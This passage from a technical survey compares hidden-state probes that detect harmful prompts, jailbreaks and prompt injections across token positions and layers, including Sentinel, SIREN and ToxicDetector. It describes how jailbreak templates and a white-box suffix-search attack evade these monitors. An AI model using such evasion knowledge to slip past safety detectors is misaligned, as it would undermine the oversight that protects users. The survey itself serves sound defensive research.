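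One possible explanation is that the last template token reflects the reply the model is about to give. A direct harmful request should then be easier to detect there if the model is about to refuse it. An e-mail with a hidden instruction may not trigger a refusal, so the last template token would lack that signal. This is a guess, and score shifts could explain part of the pattern. LLMail and HarmBench contain only unsafe prompts, so accuracy on them is recall, which a downward shift in scores would lower even if the ranking of prompts stayed the same.

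Anyone building a detector should therefore test both positions on the kind of attack it has to catch. Two papers' "last-token" results may also come from different hidden states.

### Unsafe evidence at earlier tokens

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) looked for signs of unsafe input that a last-token probe misses. It used probes modeled on *SafeSwitch*, which shrinks the hidden state to 64 numbers before classifying it. Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts for three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The test used harmful requests from SorryBench, a public set of requests that models should refuse, first unchanged and then inside jailbreak templates.

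The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests on every model. When the same requests were wrapped in the templates, the probes caught 72% on Llama, 87% on Mistral and 64% on OLMo3. The wrapping caused this drop, since the probes could detect harmful requests from other sources when they were plain, catching at least 96% of those in HarmBench and AdvBench.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because the probes already flagged too many safe prompts. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, they flagged 23% of the prompts with Llama, 33% with Mistral and 36% with OLMo3.

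#### What the probe cannot detect

Doda first tested whether 64 numbers were too few. Using 1,024 instead raised detection of wrapped requests from 72% to 78% on Llama, barely changed it on Mistral, and lowered it from 64% to 56% on OLMo3.

Doda then took the difference between average hidden states, which gives a direction, and calculated how much of its squared length lies in the 64 dimensions that the probe can use. The share was 9% to 13% for the direction from plain harmless prompts to plain harmful ones, but only 2.4% to 3.5% for the direction from plain harmless prompts to missed jailbreaks. A random direction among 4,096 dimensions would have about 1.6%, so the probe could use very little of what set the missed jailbreaks apart. It had learned how plain harmful requests differ from plain harmless ones, and the templates moved the last token's state away from that difference.

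#### Scores along the prompt

Doda then ran the same probes at every token of the prompt. The three probes had missed 696 jailbreaks between them, and a text search found the original request in 279 of these. In all 279, the probe gave an unsafe score at the request and a safe score at the last token.

Max-pooling, which uses the highest score at any token instead of the last token's score, flagged every jailbreak but also every safe prompt in XSTest. On Llama, safe prompts had an average score of 0.229 at the last token, while their highest scores averaged 0.998.

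These false alarms have at least two causes. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores on other tokens may mean little. The hidden state at an early token is also computed without the words after it, and those words may make the prompt harmless, as in the question about killing a process. Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely because one high score is enough to flag the prompt. If each of 50 tokens had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of safe prompts would be flagged.

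The false alarms also weaken the finding about the 279 jailbreaks, because the same probe that gives a high score at the harmful request also gives one somewhere in every safe prompt. Max-pooling can work better when a probe is trained with it on all positions, like the probes for very long inputs in a later section.

#### The trajectory model

Doda therefore used the whole sequence of hidden states across the user's text, which the paper calls a trajectory. The method first compresses each token's state to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training states vary most. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and one to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as switching between a few unobserved conditions, here two, each of which tends to produce certain vectors. It gives every sequence a likelihood.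 The score compares the two:

s = (1/T) × [log P_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log P_safe(z₁, …, z_T)]

Here z₁ to z_T are the compressed states of the T tokens. A positive score means the sequence fits the harmful model better, and dividing by T stops long prompts from getting extreme scores just because of their length. The threshold came only from the plain training prompts.

| Model | Wrapped requests caught, last token | Wrapped requests caught, trajectory | Safe prompts flagged, last token | Safe prompts flagged, trajectory |
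|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The trajectory model caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, while flagging fewer safe prompts. But the safe prompts in this test were plain questions, and the jailbreaks came in long, unusual templates. The model may have detected the templates rather than the requests inside them. Putting harmless requests in the same templates, as Wu and Wei did for their jailbreak data, would show which it detected. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector, and calls for tests with jailbreaks of controlled length.

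### Adding a question after the prompt

A service can change what the last token's hidden state contains instead of reading more tokens. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, such as telling the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Their probe read the last token of this suffix. The suffix tokens can attend to the whole prompt, and the instruction can lead the model to gather information relevant to the classification.

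The model doesn't have to write the classification. The service keeps its stored results for the user's message, processes the suffix, reads the hidden state and then discards the suffix, so the reply is unchanged. This adds about 29 tokens of processing per prompt.

An earlier experiment on GPT-4o had shown that such instructions help. David and Fomin wanted to know which part of the instruction matters, so they compared suffixes that each added one element. Every suffix began with "CRITICAL REMINDER". They took up to 2,000 prompts from each of 13 public benchmarks, nine containing malicious prompts and four containing only benign ones. For each test, they left out one dataset, trained on the others, and ranked the left-out dataset's malicious prompts against a shared pool of benign prompts. The table shows the change in mean AUROC, in hundredths, compared with using no suffix.

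| Suffix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Make a decision, with no set format | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
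| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The malicious-or-benign suffix improved detection in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. It helped most where the probe had been weakest. On Llama, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91 on HarmBench but only from 0.98 to almost 1 on AdvBench. Qwen gained little, perhaps because its probe was already good.

Surprisingly, the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones. David and Fomin conclude that the classification format, rather than the named criterion, improves the ranking, but the evidence is mixed. Asking Llama to classify by length made its probe worse, so the format is not enough on its own. On Gemma, even the fact about the ocean produced more than a third of the full gain.

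The proposed mechanism also fits only Gemma well. Without a suffix, Gemma's directions separating malicious from benign prompts were almost unrelated from one dataset to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. A classification suffix raised this to 0.90, so a direction learned on some datasets worked better on others. But Llama's directions already transferred well without a suffix, and it still gained the most from adding one.

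The suffix's wording matters more at a strict threshold. With 1% of benign prompts flagged, the malicious-or-benign suffix raised average recall from 31% to 51% on Llama, from 18% to 42% on Gemma and from 30% to 35% on Qwen. Using the labels A and B lowered recall on Llama by 8 points, even though it raised AUROC. A service that needs few false alarms should therefore name the real classes in the suffix. Even with the malicious-or-benign suffix, the probes missed about half or more of the malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets, and Gemma's probe caught under 4% of one set of password-extraction attacks.

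Suffixes also helped probes that combine scores or states from all tokens. David and Fomin tried four such designs at two layers of each model, with five suffixes, and found an improvement in 110 of 120 cases. The best suffix varied with the design. All the prompts were single chat messages, so we do not yet know whether a suffix helps as much after a long conversation or a series of tool results.

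## Which layers carry the clearest signal?

The last token has a hidden state at every layer, so anyone building a detector must choose which layer to read. In most published comparisons, probes do best some way before the last layer, often at 60% to 80% of the model's depth. Exceptions include a set of prompt injections that one probe missed almost entirely until it read the last few layers.

### How a layer sweep works

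In a layer sweep, the builder trains one probe per layer on the same prompts and labels, scores each probe on the same held-out prompts, and plots the scores by layer to compare them.

Each layer needs its own standardisation, since hidden states differ in scale from layer to layer. Ideally, each layer also has its own penalty on large classifier weights, because a layer could look worse only because a shared penalty suits it badly.

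A sweep can skip some layers, because neighbouring layers hold mostly the same information. In their main experiments, Wu and Wei tried five depths in most models (40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of the stack), with eight penalties at each.

Relative depth is the number of layers that have contributed to a hidden state, divided by the number of layers in the model. It allows comparisons between models of different sizes. Fomin counts layers from 0, so "layer 27" of Llama-3.1-8B is the 28th of 32 layers, at a relative depth of 88%.

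### Peaks before the last layer

Wu and Wei ran the most thorough sweep, training a probe on every layer of seven Qwen2.5 base models, which have had no training as chat assistants. The task was again to tell true statements from false ones, with 100,000 labelled examples. The probes read the last template token.

| Model size | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC lost by reading the last layer instead |
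|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5 billion | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3 billion | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72 billion | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

At the first layer, the probes were close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.60. In every model, AUROC rose to a peak at a later layer and then fell. The drop from the best layer to the last was smaller in the larger models, partly because probes on those models made fewer errors to begin with.

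Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern. If the sweep used Wu and Wei's usual test set of 36,000 statements, the random error in each AUROC would be about 0.001 or 0.002. The bigger limitation is that the task was to detect truth rather than harm, and the two may be clearest at different depths.

In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compared linear probes across layers. The probes were trained to detect harm in complete records of AI agents at work, including the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the results. On Qwen3-4B, macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe records, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 (61% relative depth) and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, they used the same procedure and selected layer 16 of 32 (50%).

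The 1.9-point drop on Qwen3-4B is small. Jiao and Anderson's 95% confidence interval for the chosen probe on their test set was ±1.9 points. The validation data behind the layer curve was about four times as large, which would roughly halve that uncertainty, so the peak is probably real but shallow. The probe's input joined the last token's hidden state to the average over all tokens, so the curve doesn't describe the last token alone.

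Another of their experiments did use only the last token, on 180 pairs of agent records that were identical except for the description of the tool the agent called. In one pair, the agent passes a user's name and password to a login tool. The safe description labels the fields "username" and "password", while the unsafe one calls them "u" and "p" and explains neither. At each layer, Jiao and Anderson averaged the difference between unsafe and safe hidden states to get a direction, then used it to rank the two records in each pair left out of the average. At the best layer of the general-purpose models, the unsafe record ranked higher in 98% of pairs. The signal peaked in intermediate layers and weakened towards the last layer.

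On the same test, the verdict scores of three guard models ranked the pairs no better than chance, although directions inside the guards ranked up to 94% of them correctly. The guards' last hidden states may still have contained the information. A verdict score depends on one fixed direction, the difference between the output weights for "unsafe" and "safe", and a probe trained on the same hidden state could use a better one.

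*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) compared four blocks of neighbouring layers in Mistral-7B and got the best results from layers 13 to 26 of 32. This range, roughly 40% to 80% of the depth, fits the other results but is too wide to locate a peak.

GAVEL is also a different kind of detector, one that scores each token the model writes for elements such as making a threat or asking for payment. It normally reads attention outputs, the a(ℓ) terms that each layer adds to the residual stream, instead of the running sum. With hidden states as input, it flagged 20.4% of benign data, compared with 1.0% with attention outputs. The best layers for GAVEL may therefore not be the best for a probe on the last token's hidden state.

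### Evidence for the final layers

Fomin tested five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, leaving each of 17 datasets out of training in turn, and found the best overall results near the end of the model. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes that read the end-of-turn marker. The Mosscap dataset contains attempts to extract a secret password from the model. The last two rows are recalculated from the accuracy on each dataset and its size.

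| Left-out data | Layer 19 (63%) | Layer 23 (75%) | Layer 25 (81%) | Layer 27 (88%) | Layer 31 (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (injections) | 7.4% | 7.9% | 14.2% | 59.9% | 63.1% |
| LLMail (injections) | 58.4% | 56.4% | 72.1% | 84.0% | 71.4% |
| InjecAgent (injections) | 88.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 63.4% | 72.8% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 79.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 45.5% | 43.0% | 44.5% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
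| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 80.8% | 79.3% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| All 17 datasets, weighted by size | 71.6% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| All except BIPIA | 82.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| All except BIPIA, LLMail and Mosscap | 88.4% | 87.8% | 87.2% | 88.1% | 87.7% |

The overall average rises by about 10 points between layer 19 and layer 31, but excluding BIPIA, the largest dataset, reduces the gain to under three points. Excluding LLMail and Mosscap as well eliminates the gain and makes layer 19 narrowly the best of the five layers. Layer 19 also beats layer 31 on 11 of the 17 datasets. The final layers in this model therefore have a large advantage, but only on a few kinds of attack.

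Even the jump on BIPIA is hard to interpret, because Fomin used a threshold of 0.5 at every layer. About 95% of BIPIA's prompts are malicious, so the layer 19 probe's accuracy of 7.4% means that it caught fewer than 8% of the attacks. As with the token positions, shifted scores could explain part of the difference. AUROC at each layer would show whether they do, but Fomin compared the layers by accuracy.

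A partial repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model with 80 layers, gave a different pattern. Fomin compared layer 50, at 64% of the depth, with the last layer. Overall accuracy was 83.0% at layer 50 and 82.5% at the last layer. This time the last layer was worse on BIPIA (42.1% against 59.5%) but better on 11 of the 17 datasets. Without BIPIA, its accuracy would be 90.1%, against 87.3% for layer 50.

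BIPIA thus makes the last layer look better in the small model and worse in the large one. Layers at almost the same relative depth, 63% and 64%, also compare differently with the last layer in two models from the same developer. A depth that works well in one model can be tried first in another, but it needs to be tested there.

For three other models, Fomin reports results from the layer with the best overall accuracy. Counting from 0 as before, this was layer 43 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B (69% depth), layer 28 of 32 in Qwen3.5-4B (88% depth) and the last of 24 layers in Qwen3.5-2B. The range again shows that no fixed depth suits every model.

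### Why the signal might fade near the end

The usual explanation is that a model works out the meaning of a text in its middle layers, and its last layers turn that meaning into a prediction of the next token. Jiao and Anderson cite earlier work for this explanation, and Rozenfeld and colleagues cite similar work to support their choice of layers, but neither group tested the explanation.

The account is plausible because the model uses the last hidden state to score every token in the vocabulary, and much of what determines the next word is unrelated to whether a prompt is harmful. It also fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that most late layers make small changes, with the last few layers as an exception.

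Information from the middle layers stays in the running sum unless a later layer cancels it, and a linear probe can ignore anything added in other directions. For the signal to fade in the last layers, those layers must therefore either cancel part of it or add variation along the directions the probe uses. Too little training data is an unlikely cause of the fading Wu and Wei found, since they had 100,000 labels for probes with at most 8,192 weights.

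An experiment that Jiao and Anderson ran for another purpose provides the best evidence for the account. They fine-tuned their two models to write "safe" or "unsafe" after an agent record, then selected a probe layer again. The chosen layer moved from 22 to 33 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, and from 16 to 32 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The explanation predicts this, because once the next token is the safety label, the layers that prepare the next token should be a good place to read the label. Still, fine-tuning changed all the weights in the models, and we can't tell from the chosen layers alone how much better they were than the middle ones. A cleaner test would leave the model unchanged and alter only what it has to write next. Sweeping the layers with and without a classification suffix from the previous section would do this and show whether the peak moves.

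The account also suggests that fading should depend on the task. Whether a statement is true may have little effect on the first word of a base model's continuation. But the first word of a chat model's reply to a harmful request often begins a refusal, so the last layers should keep some of the information a harm detector needs.

Fomin's results at the last template token are consistent with this for harmful requests. Between layers 27 and 31, accuracy rose from 95.2% to 97.7% on AdvBench and stayed at 65.0% on HarmBench. It fell slightly on WildJailbreak, from 86.1% to 85.7%, and much further on a set of multilingual jailbreaks, from 66.3% to 53.4%, so the pattern doesn't hold for every attack meant to bypass refusals.

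### What might reconcile the results

#### The kind of attack

In Llama-3.1-8B, the final layers improved detection on datasets containing injections and password extraction, but not on those containing harmful requests and ordinary jailbreaks. An injection is often harmless as a request, but it can be identified because it is an instruction inside data. A model might detect this in later layers than it detects a dangerous topic.

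The results for the 70-billion-parameter model don't support this idea well. Its last layer did better than layer 50 on InjecAgent (64.8% against 28.7%) and on a small sample of LLMail. But it did worse on BIPIA, and one of its biggest gains over layer 50 was on the multilingual jailbreaks, from 50.2% to 77.5%. Within a given model, the best layer clearly depends on the kind of attack, but these results don't show a rule that carries over to other models.

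#### The model and its training

Differences between models can't fully explain why studies favor different layers. Jiao and Anderson chose a layer at 50% of the depth in Llama-3.1-8B, while Fomin got the best average at 88% in the chat version of the same model. The two studies also differ in their data and in whether they average over tokens. Jiao and Anderson selected their layer using the same six benchmarks for training and validation, while Fomin tested on datasets left out of training.

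Late layers don't always work best on unfamiliar data, though. Wu and Wei tested their truth probes on types of fact absent from training, and the best layers were still at 64% to 80% of model depth.

Chat training may matter too. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) plotted last-token hidden states at layer 25 of the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Instructions and ordinary data were much further apart in the chat version, but a two-dimensional plot of one layer can't show whether the peak moves. Wu and Wei found that 1 − AUROC was 13% to 40% lower for truth probes on the chat versions of Qwen2.5 than for those on the base versions, but their full sweep covered only the base models.

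#### The token position

In Fomin's averages, accuracy at the last template token rose from 76.5% at layer 27 to 78.9% at layer 31, while accuracy at the end-of-turn marker fell slightly, from 82.3% to 81.8%. This is evidence against the explanation that the signal fades in the last layers because they shift towards predicting the next token. If that were the cause, the fading should be worse at the last template token, which is the position that predicts the reply.

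Wu and Wei also read the last template token, yet they found a loss at the last layer in every model. Token position therefore can't explain why the two studies disagree. But it does affect which layer to choose, so a builder should sweep layers and positions together rather than fix one and then tune the other.

#### How easy the dataset is

When individual words reveal the label, probes on even the early layers should do well, because the words are present from the start. Wu and Wei tested a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs on 14 public safety datasets, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all of them. Their own statements come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the answer, which is probably why probes on the first layer performed close to chance. A comparison of layers on an easy dataset may therefore show little difference between them and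 provide little evidence about which layer would help on harder prompts.

However, a dataset's difficulty alone doesn't predict how much scores vary between layers. On Dolly, a set of harmless questions, Fomin's probes scored between 99.2% and 99.6% at all five layers. On HarmBench, their scores were much lower but also varied little, from 42.8% to 45.5%. The low HarmBench scores were therefore more likely due to the training data or the threshold than to the choice of layer.

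None of these factors explains all the results. The evidence supports using layers at about 60% to 80% of the model's depth by default, and including the final layers in the sweep whenever prompt injections are a concern.

### How to choose a layer

The builder should choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its performance on another. Jiao and Anderson set aside a fifth of each benchmark for testing before training. They used the rest to choose the layer, the way of combining tokens and the strength of the penalty, then scored the chosen probe once on the test data. They also kept records with the same scenario and user request on the same side of the split.

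Using different prompts to choose a layer and to measure its accuracy matters because the highest of many scores usually overstates the true accuracy. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe on any layer is right 90% of the time in the long run. On a test set of 1,000 prompts, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.95 points. If the errors were independent across layers, the highest score would average about 92%, even though every layer's true accuracy is 90%.

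In practice, the layers share many errors because they are similar and are tested on the same prompts. If the correlation between their errors were 0.8, the expected exaggeration would fall to about 0.9 points. With only 100 test prompts, it would be nearly three points, more than the gap between the best and last layers in Jiao and Anderson's sweep.

For the three models besides Llama-3.1-8B in the main comparison, Fomin chose the layer using the same left-out results that the paper reports, so those results are probably a little too high. Dong and colleagues did the same with their injection probes. Fomin avoided this problem for Llama-3.1-8B by reporting the last layer as the default, even though layer 27 scored half a point higher. Jiao and Anderson's chosen probe scored 80.9 in validation and 80.7 on the test set, which shows little sign of exaggeration, but the comparison doesn't isolate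 the bias because they retrained the probe on more data before the final test.

Comparing layers reliably requires some prompts from datasets that weren't used for training. Even on held-out prompts from the training datasets, probes can score so well that the layers are hard to tell apart, and the small differences that remain may not predict which layer will do best on new data.

Jiao and Anderson addressed this in a second experiment by holding out one of their six benchmarks entirely until the final test. They chose the probe's settings by leaving out each of the other five in turn, which favored settings that transferred to new data. They then trained the probe on all five and tested it on the sixth.

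Comparing the layers' recall at the same false positive rate is better than comparing it at a fixed threshold of 0.5, because it would distinguish layers that rank prompts badly from layers whose scores have only shifted, as they may have done on BIPIA.

It also helps to compare neighbouring layers before choosing one. Their hidden states are similar, so a real peak should usually be broad, and a single layer that scores far above its neighbours is suspect. On the multilingual jailbreaks, Fomin's probes scored 61.6% at layer 23, 50.7% at layer 25 and 61.4% at layer 27. With 1,034 prompts, the sampling error in each figure is only about 1.5 points. The dip more likely means that the probe's boundary was unstable on unfamiliar data, and testing only layer 25 would have been misleading.

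When several neighbouring layers do about equally well, one in the middle of the group is a safer choice than the one with the highest score. Retraining the probes on different samples of the data shows whether the same group of layers scores best each time. Fine-tuning the language model may change which layer is best, so it is worth repeating the sweep afterwards.

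## How can the hidden states of several layers be joined into one input?

The simplest way to combine several layers is to concatenate their hidden states, joining them end to end, and train one classifier on the longer vector. Some detectors first discard layers that respond alike, or numbers within the hidden states that carry little information. Others learn how much weight to give each layer.

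### Plain concatenation

For k layers, the classifier's input is:

x = [h(ℓ₁); h(ℓ₂); …; h(ℓₖ)]

The semicolons mean that one vector follows another. A linear probe on this input has separate weights for each layer:

score = w₁·h(ℓ₁) + w₂·h(ℓ₂) + … + wₖ·h(ℓₖ) + b

A linear probe on the concatenated hidden states computes a sum of one score per layer, but training sets all the weights together, so the probe can use differences between layers. The hidden state after layer 20 equals the one after layer 16 plus what layers 17 to 20 added. If the probe gives layer 20 the weights w and layer 16 the weights −w, the sum becomes w·(h(20) − h(16)), which depends only on what layers 17 to 20 added. An MLP on the same input can also respond to combinations, such as a warning sign that matters only when it appears in both layers.

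Standardisation matters more here than with one layer, because the values in hidden states usually get larger as each layer adds to them. If the values vary ten times as much at layer 28 as at layer 8, layer 8 needs weights ten times as large to change the score by the same amount, and the squared penalty on those weights is a hundred times as large. An MLP starts from small random weights, so without standardisation the layer with the larger values dominates the MLP's hidden units early in training.

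The input also grows quickly as layers are added. Joining all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B gives 131,072 numbers per prompt, which exceeds the number of prompts in many training sets. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units would need about 134 million parameters in its first layer, and saving the vectors for 100,000 prompts would take about 26 gigabytes.

Much of the joined input is repetition, since neighbouring layers hold mostly the same information. This repetition weakens the penalty on large weights. If two layers held identical copies of a useful number, a weight of 1 on one copy would give a penalty of 1² = 1. A weight of 0.5 on each copy would give the same score with a penalty of only 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The probe therefore tends to spread its weight over neighbouring layers. This can average out noise, but a penalty that suited one layer may be too weak for several, so the builder should choose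 its strength again after joining them.

### ToxicDetector

*Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents ToxicDetector, an early detector that feeds features from every layer to an MLP. It compares each prompt with short descriptions of harmful aims. GPT-4o writes a one-sentence description for each toxic example, such as one about committing crimes. A language model then writes variations, and the system keeps those that differ enough from the descriptions it already has.

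ToxicDetector runs each description through the model under protection and stores the last token's hidden state at every layer. For a new prompt, it multiplies the two sets of hidden states number by number and joins the results:

f = [h(1) ⊙ c(1); h(2) ⊙ c(2); …; h(L) ⊙ c(L)]

Here h(ℓ) comes from the prompt and c(ℓ) from the description, and ⊙ multiplies them element by element. The description's hidden states never change, so the multiplication only rescales each element of h(ℓ) by a constant. As long as none of the constants is zero, a linear probe on f could produce the same scores as one on the plain concatenation. ToxicDetector is therefore close to plain concatenation, although the rescaling may help or hinder the training of its MLP.

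The paper's introduction describes a different feature, which keeps only the largest inner product at each layer. That would give 32 numbers for a 32-layer model instead of 131,072. The researchers seem to have used the longer input. Their classifier is a five-layer MLP with about 300 million parameters, and a first layer with 131,072 inputs and 2,048 hidden units would account for 268 million of them.

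ToxicDetector averaged 97.6% accuracy over seven language models, with a false positive rate of 1.9%. The data were 1,000 harmless prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real users' chats, and 1,750 toxic prompts from research benchmarks, with half used for training. On a second dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, accuracy was 96.4% and the false positive rate was 2.0%. An older method that reads only the last layer was 92.4% accurate on the first dataset, but it also lacks ToxicDetector's generated descriptions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra layers.

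### Sentinel: dropping layers that respond alike

Sentinel, a detector by the Liu group that reported the 60-point last-token result, removes redundant layers before joining the rest. It starts with a separate MLP probe on the last token at every layer, each with 100 hidden units. It then selects layers in two steps.

The first step keeps only the layers whose probes have an AUROC above a threshold. The second step compares how the remaining probes respond to harmful prompts that the researchers altered in 16 ways. One alteration adds a prefix saying the content is fictional, and another asks the model to imagine being a detective. A layer's scores on the alterations form its behaviour vector. The program goes through the layers from the highest AUROC to the lowest and keeps a layer only if its behaviour vector differs enough from those of the layers it has already kept.

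Sentinel then joins the hidden states of the kept layers, not their probes' scores, and trains a new MLP on them, again with 100 hidden units. (Liu and colleagues call this final classifier a logistic regression in one place but an MLP in two others.)

#### The selection rule on a small example

The scores below are invented. The rule requires an AUROC above 0.90 and a cosine similarity below 0.90 with every layer already kept.

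| Layer | AUROC | Score on fiction prefix | Score on role play | Score on question form | Highest similarity to a kept layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | none kept yet | keep |
| 21 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.997 | drop |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.79 | keep |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.997 | drop |
| 31 | 0.93 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.84 | keep |
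| 2 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | not compared | drop |

The final classifier uses layers 9, 20 and 31. Layer 21 behaves almost exactly like layer 20, so it is left out. Layer 9 is included because it detects role play, which layer 20 mostly misses.

The example also shows two weaknesses of the rule. First, a layer can look different just by being worse, so the rule keeps layer 31 even though it adds little. Layer 31 misses two kinds of attack and is only slightly better than layer 20 on the third. Second, the choice depends on small differences in AUROC. If layer 21 had scored 0.99, the rule would have kept it and dropped layer 20.

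Liu and colleagues tested how much the exact choice of layers matters by replacing the selected layers with another group that had a similar pattern of similarities. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 90.3%, so the choice had some effect but was not critical. They do not publish their two thresholds. The scales on their maps of similarity between layers run below zero, but the cosine similarity of vectors without negative numbers cannot be negative, so the program may have used correlation instead.

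#### Chosen layers and results

The table gives Sentinel's layers and its accuracy on four test sets. I2P, MMA and SneakyPrompt contain image-generator prompts, many of them disguised or indirect. The "Labelled" set mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text.

| Model | Chosen layers | SneakyPrompt | I2P | MMA | Labelled | AUROC on Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1, 3, 6, 10, 12, 19, 21 of 28 | 94.8% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 83.9% | 0.72 |
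| Qwen2.5-7B | 1, 3, 6, 8, 14, 20 of 28 | 94.3% | 88.0% | 95.9% | 83.7% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3, 4, 9, 12, 19, 24, 31 of 36 | 93.2% | 88.6% | 99.5% | 84.4% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1, 4, 7, 12, 16, 21, 28, 32 of 36 | 95.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% | 84.5% | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1, 2, 3, 6, 20 of 28 | 95.0% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 84.4% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1, 6, 9, 11, 20 of 32 | 96.3% | 96.5% | 97.6% | 84.3% | 0.78 or 0.88 |

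The last AUROC has two values because Liu and colleagues report 0.783 in one table and 0.883 in another.

Sentinel mostly uses earlier layers; only 11 of the 38 layers in the table are in the second half of their models. In Llama-3.1-8B, only one of the five selected layers is in the second half (layer 20, at 63% of the depth). The five layers together supply 20,480 numbers, so the final MLP has about two million parameters.

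The training data probably explains why early layers were selected. The explicit prompts and home scenes that Liu and colleagues used differ so much in vocabulary that a probe can separate them even at a very early layer. On Qwen3-4B, the probes already separated them well at the first layer. When nearly every layer passes the AUROC test, the selection depends mostly on the similarity rule, which favours layers that are far apart.

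#### Why the results are weaker than they look

Sentinel's accuracy of about 84% on Labelled is no better than flagging every prompt, since the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 84% of the prompts are unsafe. These figures also imply that Sentinel flagged between 91% and nearly 100% of the safe prompts, depending on the model. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 5% to 26% of the unsafe prompts. An ordinary text classifier for sexual content had an AUROC of 0.84 on the same set, higher than Sentinel's on every model except perhaps Llama-3.1-8B.

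On the other three sets, Sentinel flagged no safe prompts. Such a large difference suggests that the safe prompts in these sets resembled the home scenes from training, although Liu and colleagues don't say where these prompts came from. The high accuracy on these sets shows that Sentinel can recognise disguised descriptions of explicit images, but it is weak evidence of how rarely Sentinel would raise false alarms in ordinary use.

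Sentinel's threshold also transferred badly. With Qwen3-4B, Sentinel ranked every unsafe SneakyPrompt example above every safe one, giving an AUROC of 1, but it missed 17% of the unsafe prompts because they scored below 0.5.

Liu and colleagues also compared Sentinel with three other detectors that use a model's internals. On a set of jailbreak prompts called PIJ, Sentinel was 91.2% accurate and the best of the others was 71.8% accurate. If PIJ contains only jailbreaks, as they describe it, these figures measure recall, and a detector could score 100% by flagging every prompt. On Labelled, Sentinel's lead was smaller, at 84.3% to 81.7%, and flagging every prompt would have matched Sentinel's accuracy.

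They then attacked Sentinel with a program that uses full knowledge of the detector to search for a string of characters to add to a harmful prompt. The attack beat a version that used one layer every time, in 13 steps on average. Against versions that used several layers, it succeeded at most 58% of the time in up to 500 steps. Using several layers therefore made Sentinel harder to beat, but not secure.

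The attack may also have been harder than necessary, because the researchers' loss used the separate layer probes, so the program had to evade the probe at every selected layer. A real attacker would only need to lower the final MLP's score.

### SIREN: selecting numbers within each layer

Sentinel keeps or drops whole layers, whereas SIREN, described in *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), selects the most informative numbers from each layer. SIREN averages hidden states over all the tokens instead of using only the last token's, and it can also use the outputs of the feed-forward networks.

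#### Selecting the numbers

SIREN first trains a linear probe on each layer with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, whereas the more common squared penalty only makes them small. SIREN then ranks the numbers in each layer by the size of their weights and keeps the top-ranked ones until their combined share of the total weight exceeds a threshold η.

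If four weights have absolute values of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and η is 0.8, SIREN keeps the first two, which together make up 90% of the total. Jiao and colleagues call the selected numbers "safety neurons", although in the residual stream they are just entries in a vector.

Jiao and colleagues don't mention standardising the numbers first, and without that step a number could rank high only because it varies little. In their later work on agent records, Jiao and Anderson standardised the numbers before fitting their probes.

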